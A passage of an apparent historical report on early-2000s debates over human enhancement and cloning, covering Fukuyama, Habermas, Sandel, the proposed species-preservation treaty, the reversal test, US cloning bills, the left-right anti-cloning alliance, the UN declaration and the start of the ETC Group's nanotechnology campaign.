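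Fukuyama's proposals were moderate by comparison. He wanted a permanent ban on cloning to produce a child, partly because cloning had no strong constituency and a ban would be an easy way to show that governments could control biotechnology at all. For most other techniques he wanted a regulator with authority over both private and publicly funded laboratories. It would allow parents to screen embryos for disease but not for height or intelligence. He described the campaigners who wanted to ban whole fields, "from activists like Jeremy Rifkin to the Catholic Church", as misguided and unrealistic. In a talk at the Carnegie Council in May 2002, he said he aimed to steer technology towards therapy and away from redesigning people.

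McKibben had thought the line between repair and improvement too blurred to use. Fukuyama agreed that it was blurred but used it anyway, with Ritalin as his example. He believed that attention deficit disorder was probably one end of a normal range of behaviour, so there was no clear boundary between treating it and enhancing a healthy child. American regulators still restricted the drug to people with a prescription. This is a good counterexample to the claim that a vague line can't be enforced, although Fukuyama also thought doctors overprescribed Ritalin, which suggests how such lines move.

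Fukuyama's step from Factor X to limits on enhancement raises more problems. The philosopher David Hull, whom Fukuyama quotes, could not see why people must all be essentially the same to have rights. Fukuyama replied that they must be the same in one critical respect to have equal rights. That seems right, but it only requires everyone to reach a threshold. By his own account, adults already differ in how much reason and conscience they have, and democracies still give them one vote each. A woman with an engineered memory and her unengineered neighbour would both have everything on his list, so both would still have Factor X.

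Fukuyama's remaining argument is a political prediction that engineered people may stop believing in equality, whatever philosophers can show. This could happen, but he also thought it plausible that voters would demand that the state use the same technology to raise the least gifted. He wrote that nobody could know which outcome was more likely. His argument therefore justifies controlling who gets enhancement better than it justifies protecting the genome as it is. *Toward a More Communitarian Future*, a review in the Michigan Law Review, similarly found him compelling about the dangers but less so about how a liberal democracy should govern them.

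### Whether a designed child can own its life

The best argument available to McKibben was that a designed child begins life under somebody else's plan. Habermas had already based a theory on that idea in lectures in 2000 and 2001, shortly after a public quarrel about the subject in Germany. In 1999 the philosopher Peter Sloterdijk had suggested that people would soon be unable to refuse the power to select their offspring, and Habermas was among those who condemned him.

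In *The Future of Human Nature*, Habermas (2003) accepted that modern philosophy should not tell people how to live, and that a just society lets them choose. He still objected to parents who choose enhancement, on the grounds that the freedom to choose a life has preconditions. He took from Søren Kierkegaard the idea that people become themselves by looking back over their own history, regretting parts of it, and taking responsibility for what they do next. According to Mary Varney Rorty's summary, this view assumes that all people are authors of their own lives and approach one another as persons of equal birth.

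Jürgen Habermas argued that a genetically designed child might be unable to regard its body as simply its own, and could never stand in the same relation to its parents as they stood in to it. A child raised to be a concert musician can argue, sulk and eventually leave, but parents who choose a child's genes do so before the child exists to object. Habermas feared that each generation would make such decisions for the next, and that nobody could be held accountable for them.

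Habermas would have allowed doctors to treat embryos, because they can reasonably assume that the future person would consent. Levy's review of Habermas's book, also titled *The Future of Human Nature*, describes the resulting limit as strict, since it permits only interventions that prevent very serious congenital defects. Habermas also distrusted embryo research and embryo screening, which he thought people might one day see as first steps towards a "liberal eugenics" governed by supply and demand.

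But genes do not determine how a child will live. A girl whose parents paid for musical ability can become a lawyer. She can accept or reject their hopes like any other fact about her past, and by Kierkegaard's account people become authors of their lives by accepting and rejecting such facts. A general advantage, such as a stronger immune system, does not point towards a particular career. Defenders of Habermas can answer that she keeps the genes her parents chose even if she gives up the violin, and that one person has still designed another. This reply is persuasive for narrow traits, such as the extra piety that Stock imagined parents buying, but much less so for good health. A child who never learned of the purchase would not have the problem Habermas describes.

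### Giftedness

Sandel thought that most of these arguments missed the point. The New York Sun's *The Hubris of Genetic Enhancement* traces his argument from a 2002 paper for the Council to an Atlantic essay and then a short book. In the essay, *The Case Against Perfection* (2004), Sandel set aside the fear that enhancement would turn people into machines. As Books & Culture's *Content & Context* (2004) quotes him, "The problem is not the drift to mechanism but the drive to mastery." In his view, enhanced people would have too much control over themselves and their children, whereas McKibben feared they would have too little.

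Sandel's premise is that talents and children are gifts, meaning that they are never wholly the work of the people who have them. He argued that appreciating this makes people humble about success and open to children who turn out differently from what they expected, and that people who choose traits to suit a preference gradually lose this habit. He also expected society to become less willing to share the costs of misfortune. People share them partly because they know that their own luck might have been worse, and those who believed they had earned their genes might see no reason to do so. Fukuyama had made almost the same point about the children of rich parents.

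Sandel's argument is hard to translate into law because it concerns an attitude. It supports healing and discourages ordering a taller child, but the same attitude can drive parents who never go to a clinic. When critics pointed out that genetic enhancement resembles the intensive coaching that ambitious parents already buy, Sandel agreed and concluded that the coaching was also a problem. His position is consistent, but few legislators would want to regulate such coaching.

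A worse difficulty for Sandel's idea of giftedness is that some of nature's gifts are unwelcome. The President's Council on Bioethics made this point in the last chapter of *Beyond Therapy*, noting that nature also gives people smallpox and cancer. Sandel could reply that medicine restores a natural function disturbed by disease, but a vaccine gives a healthy child new resistance, and hardly anyone considers vaccination hubris. People need some independent idea of health or of a good life to decide which gifts to keep, and giftedness then adds a reason to be modest in applying that idea.

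### A treaty to preserve the species

Annas, Andrews and Isasi came closest to a legal text. Their 2002 paper, *Protecting the Endangered Human*, proposed a "Convention on the Preservation of the Human Species", which they had discussed with other scholars at a conference in Boston in September 2001. The convention would require governments to make it a crime to start a pregnancy, or any other form of gestation such as in an artificial womb, with a cloned embryo or with an embryo, egg or sperm that had been intentionally altered in a heritable way. Governments would also have to oversee fertility clinics, and no country could join with reservations.

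The proposed convention had no expiry date and, unlike the limits Fukuyama and Habermas favoured, no exception for serious disease. It was narrower than Kass's ban in one respect, because the lawyers left each country to decide whether to prohibit creating cloned embryos for research.

They wrote the prohibitions around pregnancy because existing laws had gaps. Germany and Spain banned creating a genetically identical human being, but a clone usually carries a little DNA from the woman who supplied the egg, so it is not quite identical to the person cloned. British law defined an embryo by fertilisation, so in November 2001 a court held that the law did not cover cloned embryos. Parliament had to pass a new act within about two weeks. A higher court later reversed the ruling. This wording also protects the convention from Macklin's criticism, because although the preamble appeals to dignity,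 a judge would only have to decide whether someone had started a forbidden pregnancy.

Annas and his fellow lawyers argued that human rights depend on membership of a single species. They expected cloning to lead to attempts to make better children, which could produce a new species or subspecies if they succeeded. Its members might regard existing humans as fit for slavery, and existing humans might attack first out of fear. For this reason, the lawyers called the techniques potential weapons of mass destruction and the unaccountable genetic engineer "a potential bioterrorist". They also argued that no scientist or company has the right to redesign a species to which everyone belongs, so the decision should go to a body that represents everyone, and the only one they could think of was the United Nations.

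They also took an argument directly from the environmentalists. They quoted the precautionary principle in nearly the words of the Wingspread statement, which puts the burden of proof on the proponent of an activity. They argued that the only way to shift this burden is to outlaw the activity first, so that anyone who wants to proceed must persuade a legislature to change the law. The Wingspread participants had not spelled out this conclusion.

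The argument that cloning a baby could lead to genocide depends on many steps, and the first is doubtful. A clone copies an existing genome, so it adds no new kind of person. Populations become separate species only after many generations without interbreeding, and a few thousand engineered children would probably grow up to marry whomever they liked. The lawyers could answer that people have massacred one another over far smaller differences. That is true, but history also shows that the danger lies in how groups treat each other, and genetics would be one of many pretexts.

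In 2002, Annas and colleagues considered the danger to mothers and children sufficient grounds for a treaty banning cloning, even without the genocide argument. By their figures, only 3 to 5 percent of attempts in animals led to a successful pregnancy, and a third of the offspring died around birth. But this reason would no longer apply if cloning became safe. A panel of the US National Academies, which also wanted a ban, recommended reviewing the science within five years and would have reconsidered the ban if cloning became safe and a broad public discussion favoured the change. The lawyers therefore needed the claim about the species to justify a permanent ban.

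The lawyers discussed their hardest case, a couple who both have sickle cell anaemia, in a footnote. All their children would inherit the disease, so the couple could not select a healthy embryo, as Hayes had recommended. Only a heritable change could give them a healthy child who was genetically theirs. The lawyers answered that the procedure might fail or cause harm, and that a sufficiently serious risk would override even a constitutional right to use it. But the convention would still forbid the procedure if it became reliable, and the couple would be denied such a child to prevent a catastrophe that the child would do nothing to bring about.

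No government adopted the convention. France and Germany had asked the UN in August 2001 for a treaty limited to reproductive cloning, and about 80 countries attended the first meeting, where support was almost unanimous. The United States insisted on banning research cloning too. In November 2003 a UN committee voted 80 to 79 to suspend the talks, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *2003 CGS Report on the UN Cloning Treaty Negotiations* (2003).

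### The reversal test

Supporters of enhancement suspected that many of these objections were a dislike of change in disguise. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, offered a way to check. Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord were philosophers at Oxford, and Bostrom had helped to found the World Transhumanist Association. They asked readers to imagine a safe and affordable way of raising human intelligence. The test then goes as follows:

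1. Propose a small rise in everyone's intelligence and ask a critic whether the overall consequences would be good or bad. Suppose the critic answers that they would be bad.
2. Propose a fall of the same size. A critic who thinks this would be an improvement is at least consistent, but few people will say so.
3. If the critic thinks the fall would be bad too, ask why the present level should be better than the levels on both sides of it.
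4. If the critic has no good reason, suspect status quo bias, which is an unjustified preference for things as they are.

Some notation shows why the third step is persuasive. Let *V*(*x*) be how well things go when average intelligence is *x*, let *x*₀ be today's average, and let *d* be the size of the change. The critic believes that *V*(*x*₀ + *d*) < *V*(*x*₀) and also that *V*(*x*₀ − *d*) < *V*(*x*₀). If *V* changes smoothly, both can be true only if *V* has a peak between *x*₀ − *d* and *x*₀ + *d*. Intelligence could take a wide range of values, and few of them are likely to be peaks. It would be a coincidence if evolution, which does not select for how well societies go, had left average intelligence near one. The burden of proof therefore moves to the critic. *Reversal test*, an entry on LessWrong, applies the same check to lifespan by suggesting that anyone who thinks longer lives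 would be bad should consider whether shorter ones would be good.

Critics can sometimes carry that burden by arguing that the change itself would do harm or carry risks, even if the new level would be better. Bostrom and Ord designed a second test for this reply. Suppose a poison that nobody can remove enters the water and will make everyone slightly less intelligent. People take a gene therapy that exactly cancels the effect, and most critics would approve. Years later the poison is about to disappear, and if nobody acts, intelligence will rise above its old level. A critic who says people should not undo the therapy to prevent this rise has accepted the higher level, and will find it hard to keep calling it harmful.

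Bostrom and Ord concluded that, without status quo bias, the consequentialist case for cognitive enhancement is very strong. They did not claim that preferring the status quo is always a mistake. Clarke (2016) argued that critics can meet the burden of proof in another way that Bostrom and Ord had missed, and that their reversal test is useful in fewer situations than they thought.

The test compares the consequences of different levels of something, so it affects some of the five arguments more than others. It applies readily to Kass's repugnance at a longer life or a better memory. It is harder to apply to his repugnance at cloning, which has no level that could be raised or lowered. The test also challenges Fukuyama's claim about emotions. If making people less aggressive would damage them, he has to explain why making them more aggressive would not be an improvement. He answers that human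 emotions work as a connected whole. This is a reason to be careful with large changes, but it does not show that the present mixture is the best one.

The test does not refute his argument about equality or the lawyers' argument about conflict between species. Both concern gaps between groups, and lowering the intelligence of the poor would open a gap just as surely as raising that of the rich. Their predictions may still be wrong. Habermas's argument is even less vulnerable to the test, since parents who made a child less intelligent would be making the same one-sided decision.

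Sandel can say something similar about mastery, but his claim about solidarity is about consequences. If people would care less for one another when chance played a smaller part in their children's talents, would they care more if it played a larger part? A lottery that gave couples other people's embryos would increase the role of chance, but Sandel would surely oppose it. He would then have to explain why the natural amount of luck is the right amount.

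### Joy and intelligent machines

Joy had little influence on these arguments. Kass wrote his essay on repugnance three years before Joy's appeared. Annas and colleagues mention neither Joy nor intelligent machines, even though they compared genetics to the atomic bomb and feared that a single scientist might endanger everyone, as Joy did. Habermas and Sandel were concerned with what parents may do to children, and neither argument depends on relinquishment or on a prediction about machines.

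The links among the critics are much easier to document. Three of them served on the same Council. Annas and colleagues cite Kass and Fukuyama, and Fukuyama's preface thanks Kass and Hayes. The preface also thanks Gregory Stock, so being thanked there does not prove agreement.

Fukuyama cited Joy but disagreed with him. He mentioned Joy's fear of self-copying nanotechnology and called such threats "the easiest to deal with because they are so obvious". He reasoned that people who expect a machine to kill them will protect themselves, and that people had so far controlled machines reasonably well. He worried much more about technologies that do harm while giving people what they want.

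This leaves out the main part of Joy's argument. Later in the same book, Fukuyama gave two reasons why nuclear weapons had been fairly easy to control: everyone could see that they were dangerous, and they required large, expensive installations that were hard to hide. Joy argued that the newer technologies would not need such installations, and a danger that thousands of people can create is hard to stop even when it is obvious.

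Only Fukuyama's argument, of the five, discusses artificial intelligence at any length, and he treated it as a question about what makes human beings special. He suspected that machines would come very close to human intelligence, but he did not see how they could acquire feelings. An engineer could build a robot that pulled its hand out of a fire without feeling pain, and nobody could tell the difference from the outside. To show how much feelings matter, he borrowed a thought experiment from the political theorist Robert McShea about two creatures on a desert island, both able to reason and talk. One has a lion's body and human emotions, and the other has a human body and a lion's emotions. Most people would rather befriend the creature with human emotions.

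Fukuyama concluded that a machine without feelings would have no claim to the respect people owe one another, and that nobody would care if someone turned it off for good. He thought that if Kurzweil and Moravec proved right about conscious machines, the damage would be to human dignity, since people would turn out to be complicated machines themselves. Although a machine as intelligent as a person could be dangerous without having feelings, he did not ask what it might do or whether its owners would always be able to turn it off.

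## The left-right alliance against human cloning, 2001 to 2005

Kass, Fukuyama and Annas disagreed about what was wrong with cloning a child, but all three wanted a law against it. In 2001 the United States seemed likely to pass one. Hardly anyone in Congress defended cloning babies, and the argument there was over cloning embryos that nobody intended to turn into babies.

Reproductive and research cloning begin the same way, as the President's Council on Bioethics explained in *Human Cloning and Human Dignity* (2002). A scientist removes the nucleus from an egg and replaces it with the nucleus of a body cell from the person to be copied. In reproductive cloning, a doctor then transfers the embryo to a womb. In research cloning, which supporters called therapeutic cloning, scientists take the embryo apart after a few days for its stem cells, which can develop into any type of cell in the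 body. A patient's immune system might accept these cells because they would carry the patient's own DNA. Nobody had yet obtained stem cells this way. In November 2001 American researchers announced the first cloned human embryos, but these died when they had about six cells.

Anyone drafting a law against cloned babies had to decide what to do about cloned embryos in laboratories. Opponents of abortion wanted to ban both. Some environmentalists and feminists came close to agreeing with them, for different reasons.

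### The rival bills

Dave Weldon, a Florida Republican, sponsored a House bill to ban human cloning for both reproduction and research. It would also have banned importing a cloned embryo or anything made from one, so Americans could not have used treatments derived from cloned embryos abroad. Offenders would have faced up to ten years in prison and civil penalties starting at $1 million, according to *House Votes to Criminalize* by the American Society for Cell Biology, which supported research cloning. Jim Greenwood, a Pennsylvania Republican, offered a substitute that banned cloning a child but let scientists clone embryos for research. On 31 July 2001 the House rejected Greenwood's version by 249 votes to 178 (Voteview, *107th Congress > House > Vote 300*, 2001), then passed Weldon's by 265 to 162.

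In the Senate, Sam Brownback, a Kansas Republican, and Mary Landrieu, a Louisiana Democrat, wanted to ban cloning for both reproduction and research. Dianne Feinstein and Edward Kennedy wanted to ban only reproductive cloning, as did Tom Harkin and Arlen Specter in a separate bill. Richard Hayes's group proposed a compromise between these positions in March 2002, and the President's Council proposed another in July.

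| Proposal | Cloning a child | Cloning embryos for research |
|---|---|---|
| Weldon; Brownback and Landrieu | Ban | Ban |
| Hayes's group | Ban | Moratorium with no fixed end |
| Majority of the President's Council | Ban | Four-year moratorium |
| Greenwood; Feinstein and Kennedy; Harkin and Specter | Ban | Allowed |

Every bill in the table has the same first-column entry, yet Congress enacted none of them. USCCB's *Letter to Senate on the Harkin/Feinstein Cloning Bill (S. 2439)* (2002) gives part of the reason. The Catholic bishops objected that the bill would let scientists create unlimited numbers of cloned embryos and then try to ensure that all of them died before birth. On the other side, BIO, the biotechnology industry's trade group, opposed even a two-year moratorium on research. Each side preferred no law to the other's. National Journal's *Cloning Begets Diverse Factions* (2002)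 found the Senate in virtual deadlock that April, and the Senate never voted on the bills.

The House passed the complete ban again in February 2003, by 241 to 155, according to ProPublica's *House Vote 39*. It rejected Greenwood's substitute by 231 to 174 but agreed to have government auditors assess within two years whether the ban needed changing, as the Women's Congressional Policy Institute reported. The Senate did not act on that bill either. In 2007, the Democrats who controlled the House brought up a bill banning only reproductive cloning, under a procedure that required a two-thirds majority. It failed by 213 to 204, and ProPublica's *House Vote 439* shows 182 Republicans voting against it. Most of them would have supported a ban on reproductive cloning, but not in a bill that left research cloning legal.

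### The environmental case

Friends of the Earth opposed human cloning before this alliance and Joy's essay existed. In July 1999 it joined Physicians for Human Rights in asking the government to outlaw cloning people and altering the human germline. In February 2000 more than 150 progressives and environmentalists, including Amory Lovins and McKibben, signed an open letter against germline engineering. Friends of the Earth's *What Others are Saying About Cloning and Inheritable Genetic Modification* quotes both statements.

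The group's president, Brent Blackwelder, made the case to a Senate subcommittee in January 2002. In *Testimony of Dr. Brent Blackwelder* (2002), he based it on two principles of conservation, respect for nature and precaution. Most of his evidence concerned biological invasions. An admirer of Shakespeare had released starlings in America, and they crowded out native songbirds. Zebra mussels, which probably arrived in a tanker's ballast water, were clogging water pipes around the Great Lakes. He concluded that biological pollution reproduces itself and may be impossible to stop.

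That is a reasonable worry about heritable changes, which people would pass on to their children, but it has little to do with a cloned embryo that a scientist destroys within days. Blackwelder also had to argue that research on cloned embryos would make cloned and engineered children more likely. He opposed the Feinstein–Kennedy bill, arguing that it would permit an unregulated industry in cloned embryos, some of which people could illegally bring to birth. He asked for a ban on reproductive cloning and "at least" a moratorium on the research.

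Andrew Kimbrell, a lawyer who directed the International Center for Technology Assessment, added to that step two weeks later. Kimbrell (2002), in *Testimony of Mr. Andrew Kimbrell*, compared a ban on implanting cloned embryos to a drug law that forbade some uses of a drug while encouraging its mass production. He said enforcement would be a nightmare once a cloned embryo was inside a woman. He is right, since no decent government would want to end the pregnancy by force. But he also said research cloning would be acceptable if officials tracked the custody of every embryo.

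Alta Charo, a law professor at the University of Wisconsin who supported the research, proposed something very similar. Weiss (2002), in *Cloning Creates Odd Bedfellows*, described her proposed committee, which would approve each project, follow embryos from creation to destruction and check how scientists obtained the eggs. Weiss was surprised that neither Senate bill permitting research demanded significant oversight. On this point Kimbrell was closer to Charo than to the bishops, who would not have accepted the research under any supervision. A compromise between environmentalists and scientists was at least imaginable, but the environmentalists spent much of 2002 helping to block the scientists' bill.

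Kimbrell also distrusted promises of cures. He said researchers had reported only 37 of more than a thousand serious adverse events that might have come from gene therapy trials. After surgeons transplanted fetal cells into patients with Parkinson's disease, some patients developed violent spasms that doctors could not stop. This history is a stronger reason for strict rules on patient trials than for stopping experiments on cells in a dish.

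### A petition for a ban and a petition for a moratorium

Jeremy Rifkin, whose foundation had organised the religious leaders' letter of 1983, assembled the first of the two petitions that brought the left-wing opposition to national attention. The Nation's *Statement in Support of Legislation to Prohibit Cloning*, which appeared in January 2002, supported a law against cloning embryos "for either medical experimentation or for giving birth to a human being". It named no bill, but only Brownback's matched that description. The signers objected to a market in women's eggs, to patents on cloned embryos and to "commercial eugenics", and acknowledged that they might disagree about reproductive issues.

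*Anti-Cloning Initiative* (2021), from Rifkin's own foundation, FET, puts the number of signers at 64, while other counts go as high as 68. They included the novelist Norman Mailer, the historian Howard Zinn, the farmer and essayist Wendell Berry, the economist Herman Daly and the journalist Naomi Klein. Susan Yanow of the Abortion Access Project and Charles Margulis of Greenpeace's campaign against genetic engineering also signed. Wesley J. Smith, who wrote for the conservative Weekly Standard, was listed as an author and consumer advocate.

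Hayes wanted a different law. In 2001 his small San Francisco initiative had become the Center for Genetics and Society, based in Oakland. The Center's press release *As Vote Nears, 100 Liberal Leaders and Experts Tell U.S. Senate* (2002) described its purpose as encouraging "socially responsible governance" of the new genetic and reproductive technologies. It worked for permanent bans on cloning children and on heritable genetic change, while supporting abortion rights and most medical genetics. Hayes told Chris Mooney, writing for The American Prospect, that he had kept Rifkin and Kass off the Center's petition because both wanted a ban on research cloning.

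The Center for Genetics and Society's *Open Letter to US Senate on Human Cloning* (2002) had about 100 signers when it went out on 19 March. They asked for a ban on reproductive cloning, a moratorium on research cloning and a UN convention on the more dangerous genetic technologies. McKibben signed, as did Annas, Andrews and Isasi, the lawyers behind the proposed treaty to preserve the species. Other signers included Daniel Callahan, a founder of the Hastings Center for bioethics, the former student radical Tom Hayden, and Carolyn Raffensperger, whose network had convened the Wingspread meeting on precaution. Eleven people eventually signed both petitions, among them the feminist health writer Judy Norsigian and the sociologist Todd Gitlin.

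Nine environmental leaders had already asked the Senate for much the same things in February, in the Center for Genetics and Society's *Environmental Leaders on Cloned and Genetically Modified Humans* (2002). They also asked for a ban on heritable modification, which the March signers did not explicitly request. The nine included the heads of Greenpeace USA and the Rainforest Action Network, as well as Robert F. Kennedy Jr. of the Waterkeeper Alliance. All but the signers from Friends of the Earth and the Institute for Agriculture and Trade Policy listed their organisations for identification only.

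Alexander Capron, a law professor who signed the March letter, cited a precedent for the Center's moratorium from the 1970s, when biologists paused some of the first gene-splicing experiments until they could assess the risks and agree on precautions. Those scientists had imposed the pause on themselves, however, and knew what they were waiting for. The Center wanted time to study alternatives, inform the public and set up regulators, but didn't specify how anyone would tell when enough had been done. The American Prospect's *Sins of Petition* argued that this made the moratorium hard to distinguish from Brownback's ban. That criticism is a little unfair, because a legislature could satisfy the Center's conditions but never Brownback's. But Weiss recalled a rule from the 1970s that allowed federal money for embryo research once a special ethics board had approved it. The government never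 created the board, so the temporary restriction effectively became a ban.

### Unlikely allies

The most visible link between left and right was a joint article in the Los Angeles Times by Rifkin and William Kristol, the editor of The Weekly Standard. They warned of "a commercial eugenics civilization" and divided people into utilitarians and those who believe in the intrinsic value of human life. Reason's *Anti-Cloning Disinformation?* replied that everyone in the debate valued human life, and that the real division was over whether to use reason and compassion to reduce illness and death. Reason was right that Rifkin and Kristol had described their opponents unfairly, since a doctor who wants to cure Parkinson's disease isn't treating patients as mere means. But there was a real dispute over embryos, since most religious conservatives thought a days-old embryo had the value of a person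 and most supporters of research cloning disagreed.

Rifkin and Kristol did not share a view of embryos. The Nation's *Fusion Biopolitics*, which makes the case for the alliance in similar language, describes conservatives as defending the unborn and family values, and left activists as speaking up for women, the poor, animals and the environment. Both sides disliked turning living things into products, and they agreed on some policy. Baptist Press reported that a conservative manifesto of February 2002 called for a ban on heritable genetic engineering and for patent law that barred anyone from owning human genes and tissues, both of which Rifkin would have welcomed.

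The two sides also cooperated modestly. National Journal described three groups of opponents that coordinated by e-mail and in small meetings: the anti-abortion organisations, Kristol's Stop Human Cloning, and the left-leaning coalition around Hayes and Kimbrell. This meets the report's test for a connection because they were running a joint campaign, although the left-leaning groups had only a handful of lobbyists. The National Right to Life Committee played down its part so its new allies could approach liberal senators. An affiliate of Kristol's group spent more than $100,000 on television advertisements in North Dakota and Georgia.

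The alliance gave conservatives useful language. On *Meet the Press*, Brownback cited environmental groups' concern about "the commodification of the human species" and hardly made an anti-abortion argument, as Mooney noted in The American Prospect. It is less clear that the alliance won conservatives votes. In *Strange Clonefellows*, an article on the Washington Examiner's website, Smith counted 21 generally pro-choice members among the House majority of 2001. If all 21 had voted the other way, Weldon's bill would still have passed by 244 to 183. Converts could have mattered in the Senate, but the campaign fell short there.

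McKibben defended the alliance in the New York Times article *Unlikely Allies Against Cloning*, arguing that new technology creates new issues and so makes new alliances possible. He admitted that the coalition's position was arguably closer to that of most conservative Republicans than to that of liberals with faith in "the onward march of science". Mooney, whose articles quote these passages, thought McKibben had undone Hayes's effort to look moderate. Voting with people whose reasons you reject is not dishonest, however. The harder question for McKibben was whether he wanted Brownback's bill to pass if no moratorium was on offer. Signers of the Center's letter could avoid answering it.

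### The signers who changed their minds

Some people on Rifkin's list had signed the statement without understanding the issue. When The American Prospect telephoned signatories, Zinn asked for an explanation of the difference between stem cells and cloned embryos. He regretted signing because "I didn't really know the issues." The sociologist Stanley Aronowitz could not remember signing. Quentin Young, a former president of the American Public Health Association, had misread the statement, and by then had signed a petition in favour of research cloning. Michael Lerner, editor of the Jewish magazine Tikkun, said he had endorsed more than he believed and switched his support to the Center's letter.

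Signers then began to withdraw from this petition too. The sociologist Herbert Gans withdrew because anti-abortion groups had used it for their own purposes and so changed its political meaning. The political philosopher Michael Walzer came to think it had brought the signers too close to Brownback. These were only a few of the signers, and the reporter was hostile to both petitions. But their objection to the petition's consequences was serious, because the Senate had only two kinds of bill before it. A progressive who opposed the Feinstein–Kennedy bill therefore helped Brownback, regardless of what she had written about moratoriums.

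Mooney also disputed how far the environmental movement had joined the alliance. The Sierra Club, the League of Conservation Voters and the Union of Concerned Scientists took no position on research cloning. "Anything that gets pretty philosophical, we leave to others," the Union's press secretary told him. Some of the Sierra Club's leaders were personally sympathetic. Its executive director, Carl Pope, had told an abortion-rights convention in November 2001 that there was nothing wrong with wanting a cleverer child, but there might be something wrong with cloning to get one.

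The Center for Genetics and Society accepted that its policies overlapped with those of conservatives but disliked the label "strange bedfellows". Its page on press coverage, *2002*, complains that most reporters had failed to explain how different the two sides' reasons were. The complaint was true, and Norsigian made a similar point in a letter to The New York Times. But it did not help with the practical problem, because senators cared about the number of votes rather than the reasons behind them.

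Feminists were already arguing about a total ban in the summer of 2001, when Norsigian circulated a petition for one and the columnist Katha Pollitt was invited to sign. Pollitt (2001), in *It's a Bird. . . It's a Plane. . . It's Superclone*, agreed that trying to clone a child would endanger women and produce badly damaged babies, and she thought that was enough reason to ban it. She saw no feminist reason to ban useful medical research as well. She wrote that the technology was developing in a profit-driven system with the wrong priorities, but argued, "The enemy isn't the research, it's capitalism."

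### Eggs and cures

The argument about women's health was the most likely to persuade liberals who did not care about embryos. Researchers would need eggs, and women who supply them take hormones and undergo a surgical procedure. Kimbrell quoted a researcher's hope of 1.7 million therapies a year and calculated that, at three to five eggs each, these would require 5 to 8 million eggs annually, many of them from poor women who needed the money.

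The figure depends on every patient getting a custom-made embryo, which supporters of research thought unlikely. The immediate need was for thousands of eggs, according to *Attack of the Anti-Cloners*, an article in The Nation by an ethicist who had been speaking to patients with Parkinson's disease and to parents of children paralysed by spinal injuries. Women already sold and donated eggs to infertile couples, and people donated kidneys at much greater risk. An article in Reason predicted that scientists would learn which factors in an egg reset an adult cell, and would then no longer need eggs at all.

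Reason turned out to be right, sooner than most people expected. In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka's laboratory in Kyoto used four genes to turn adult mouse cells into cells very like embryonic stem cells, and in 2007 scientists did the same with human cells. The egg farms never appeared. The moratorium's supporters can take some credit too, because they had asked for time to explore alternatives to cloned embryos, and this was a good one. In a 2002 article, the Center for Genetics and Society had also doubted that cloning would ever be a practical source of therapies, because of its cost and difficulty. But nobody in 2002 could have promised a patient that another method would work.

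### The President's Council

The President's Council on Bioethics published its report on cloning in July 2002. Every member who took a position opposed cloning a child. On research cloning by itself, seven members favored allowing it with regulation, three wanted a moratorium and seven wanted a ban, according to the Council. The members who wanted a ban then joined the three who wanted a moratorium, so ten of the 18 recommended a four-year moratorium and a federal review of embryo research, embryo screening and genetic modification. Seven supported regulated research and one took no position, PBS NewsHour reported in *President's Council Rejects Complete Cloning Ban* (2002).

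Kass and Fukuyama were among the ten, while Sandel was among the seven, although he objected to designing children. Members could oppose enhancement without opposing research on embryos, and they divided mainly over what they thought an embryo was.

The majority argued, as the petitions had not, that scientists would have little incentive to help write good regulations while they could already do the work, but would have to help if a moratorium stopped them and they wanted to resume. This is persuasive, but it works only if opponents will accept good regulations. Most of the ten did not intend to, and had voted for a four-year moratorium because they could not get a permanent one.

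Hope Shand's objection to the moratorium proposed in 1997 also applies here, because a four-year pause beginning in 2002 would have ended long before there was anything to regulate. A South Korean team led by Hwang Woo-suk claimed in 2004 to have obtained stem cells from cloned human embryos, but it had faked the results, and scientists did not obtain such cells until 2013. Conservatives received the report with some resignation, according to Baptist Press, and Congress did not adopt its advice. In *How One Clone Leads to Another* (The New York Times, 2003), Kass wrote that this failure cast grave doubt on the country's ability to govern biotechnology.

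In January 2004 Congress did pass one related measure, an amendment by Weldon that stopped the patent office from granting patents on human organisms. Rifkin's signers had complained about such patents, though Weldon could easily have thought of the amendment without them.

### The UN declaration

The same disagreement arose at the United Nations. After countries voted by a margin of one in November 2003 to put off a treaty, Costa Rica, with American support, pressed for a ban on all human cloning, while Belgium and others wanted a treaty against reproductive cloning only. Neither side could get broad enough support, so in late 2004 they gave up on a treaty and agreed to negotiate a nonbinding declaration.

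The General Assembly adopted the United Nations Declaration on Human Cloning on 8 March 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. It calls on governments to prohibit all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life". A country can read this as permitting research cloning if it thinks the practice is compatible with dignity, or as banning it if it thinks an embryo is a human life. The declaration also asks governments to prohibit genetic engineering that may be contrary to human dignity and to prevent the exploitation of women, both of which the American left had wanted.

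Britain voted against the nonbinding UN declaration and continued to license research cloning. By holding out for a ban on all human cloning, the campaigners had lost a treaty against reproductive cloning that nearly every country would have signed. The Center's own petition had asked for a binding convention.

### Joy and machines

The two petitions, the environmental leaders' letter and the testimony of Blackwelder and Kimbrell did not mention Joy, nanotechnology or intelligent machines. Some of the campaigners knew Joy's argument. Jerry Mander, whose advertisements had praised Joy's call for relinquishment in 2000, signed Rifkin's petition, and McKibben was soon to publish a book that took its three technologies from Joy. The omission was most likely tactical, since senators were considering bills about embryos and a warning about self-copying robots would not have won them over.

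The cloning campaigners' demand still resembled Joy's more than they acknowledged. Most environmental campaigns tried to stop a product or a discharge, but a moratorium on research cloning would have stopped a line of laboratory work and prevented some knowledge from being gained. But Joy wanted to give up knowledge because anyone might use it to kill, while the campaigners feared that respectable companies would sell it.

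Members of the alliance came closest to discussing machines when they described their opponents. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Environmentalists* warns that many enthusiasts for redesigning people belonged to a wider "post-biological" project to transform plants, animals and ecosystems as well. Friends of the Earth's collection of quotations includes one from Brigitte Boisselier of Clonaid, a company tied to the Raelian sect, which believes in extraterrestrial creators. Boisselier expected that within 20 or 30 years people would upload their memories to a computer and download them into a cloned body. Friends of the Earth used the quotation to discredit cloning and did not propose any limits on computers.

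## The ETC Group's call for a nanotechnology moratorium

In July 2002 the ETC Group, a small organisation based in Winnipeg, took up nanotechnology, which the campaigners against cloning had not addressed. It asked governments to stop companies from producing new nanomaterials. A nanomaterial has structures of roughly 1 to 100 billionths of a metre and can behave differently from the same substance in bulk. In January 2003 the group added a demand about machines that nobody had yet built.

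### From seeds to atoms

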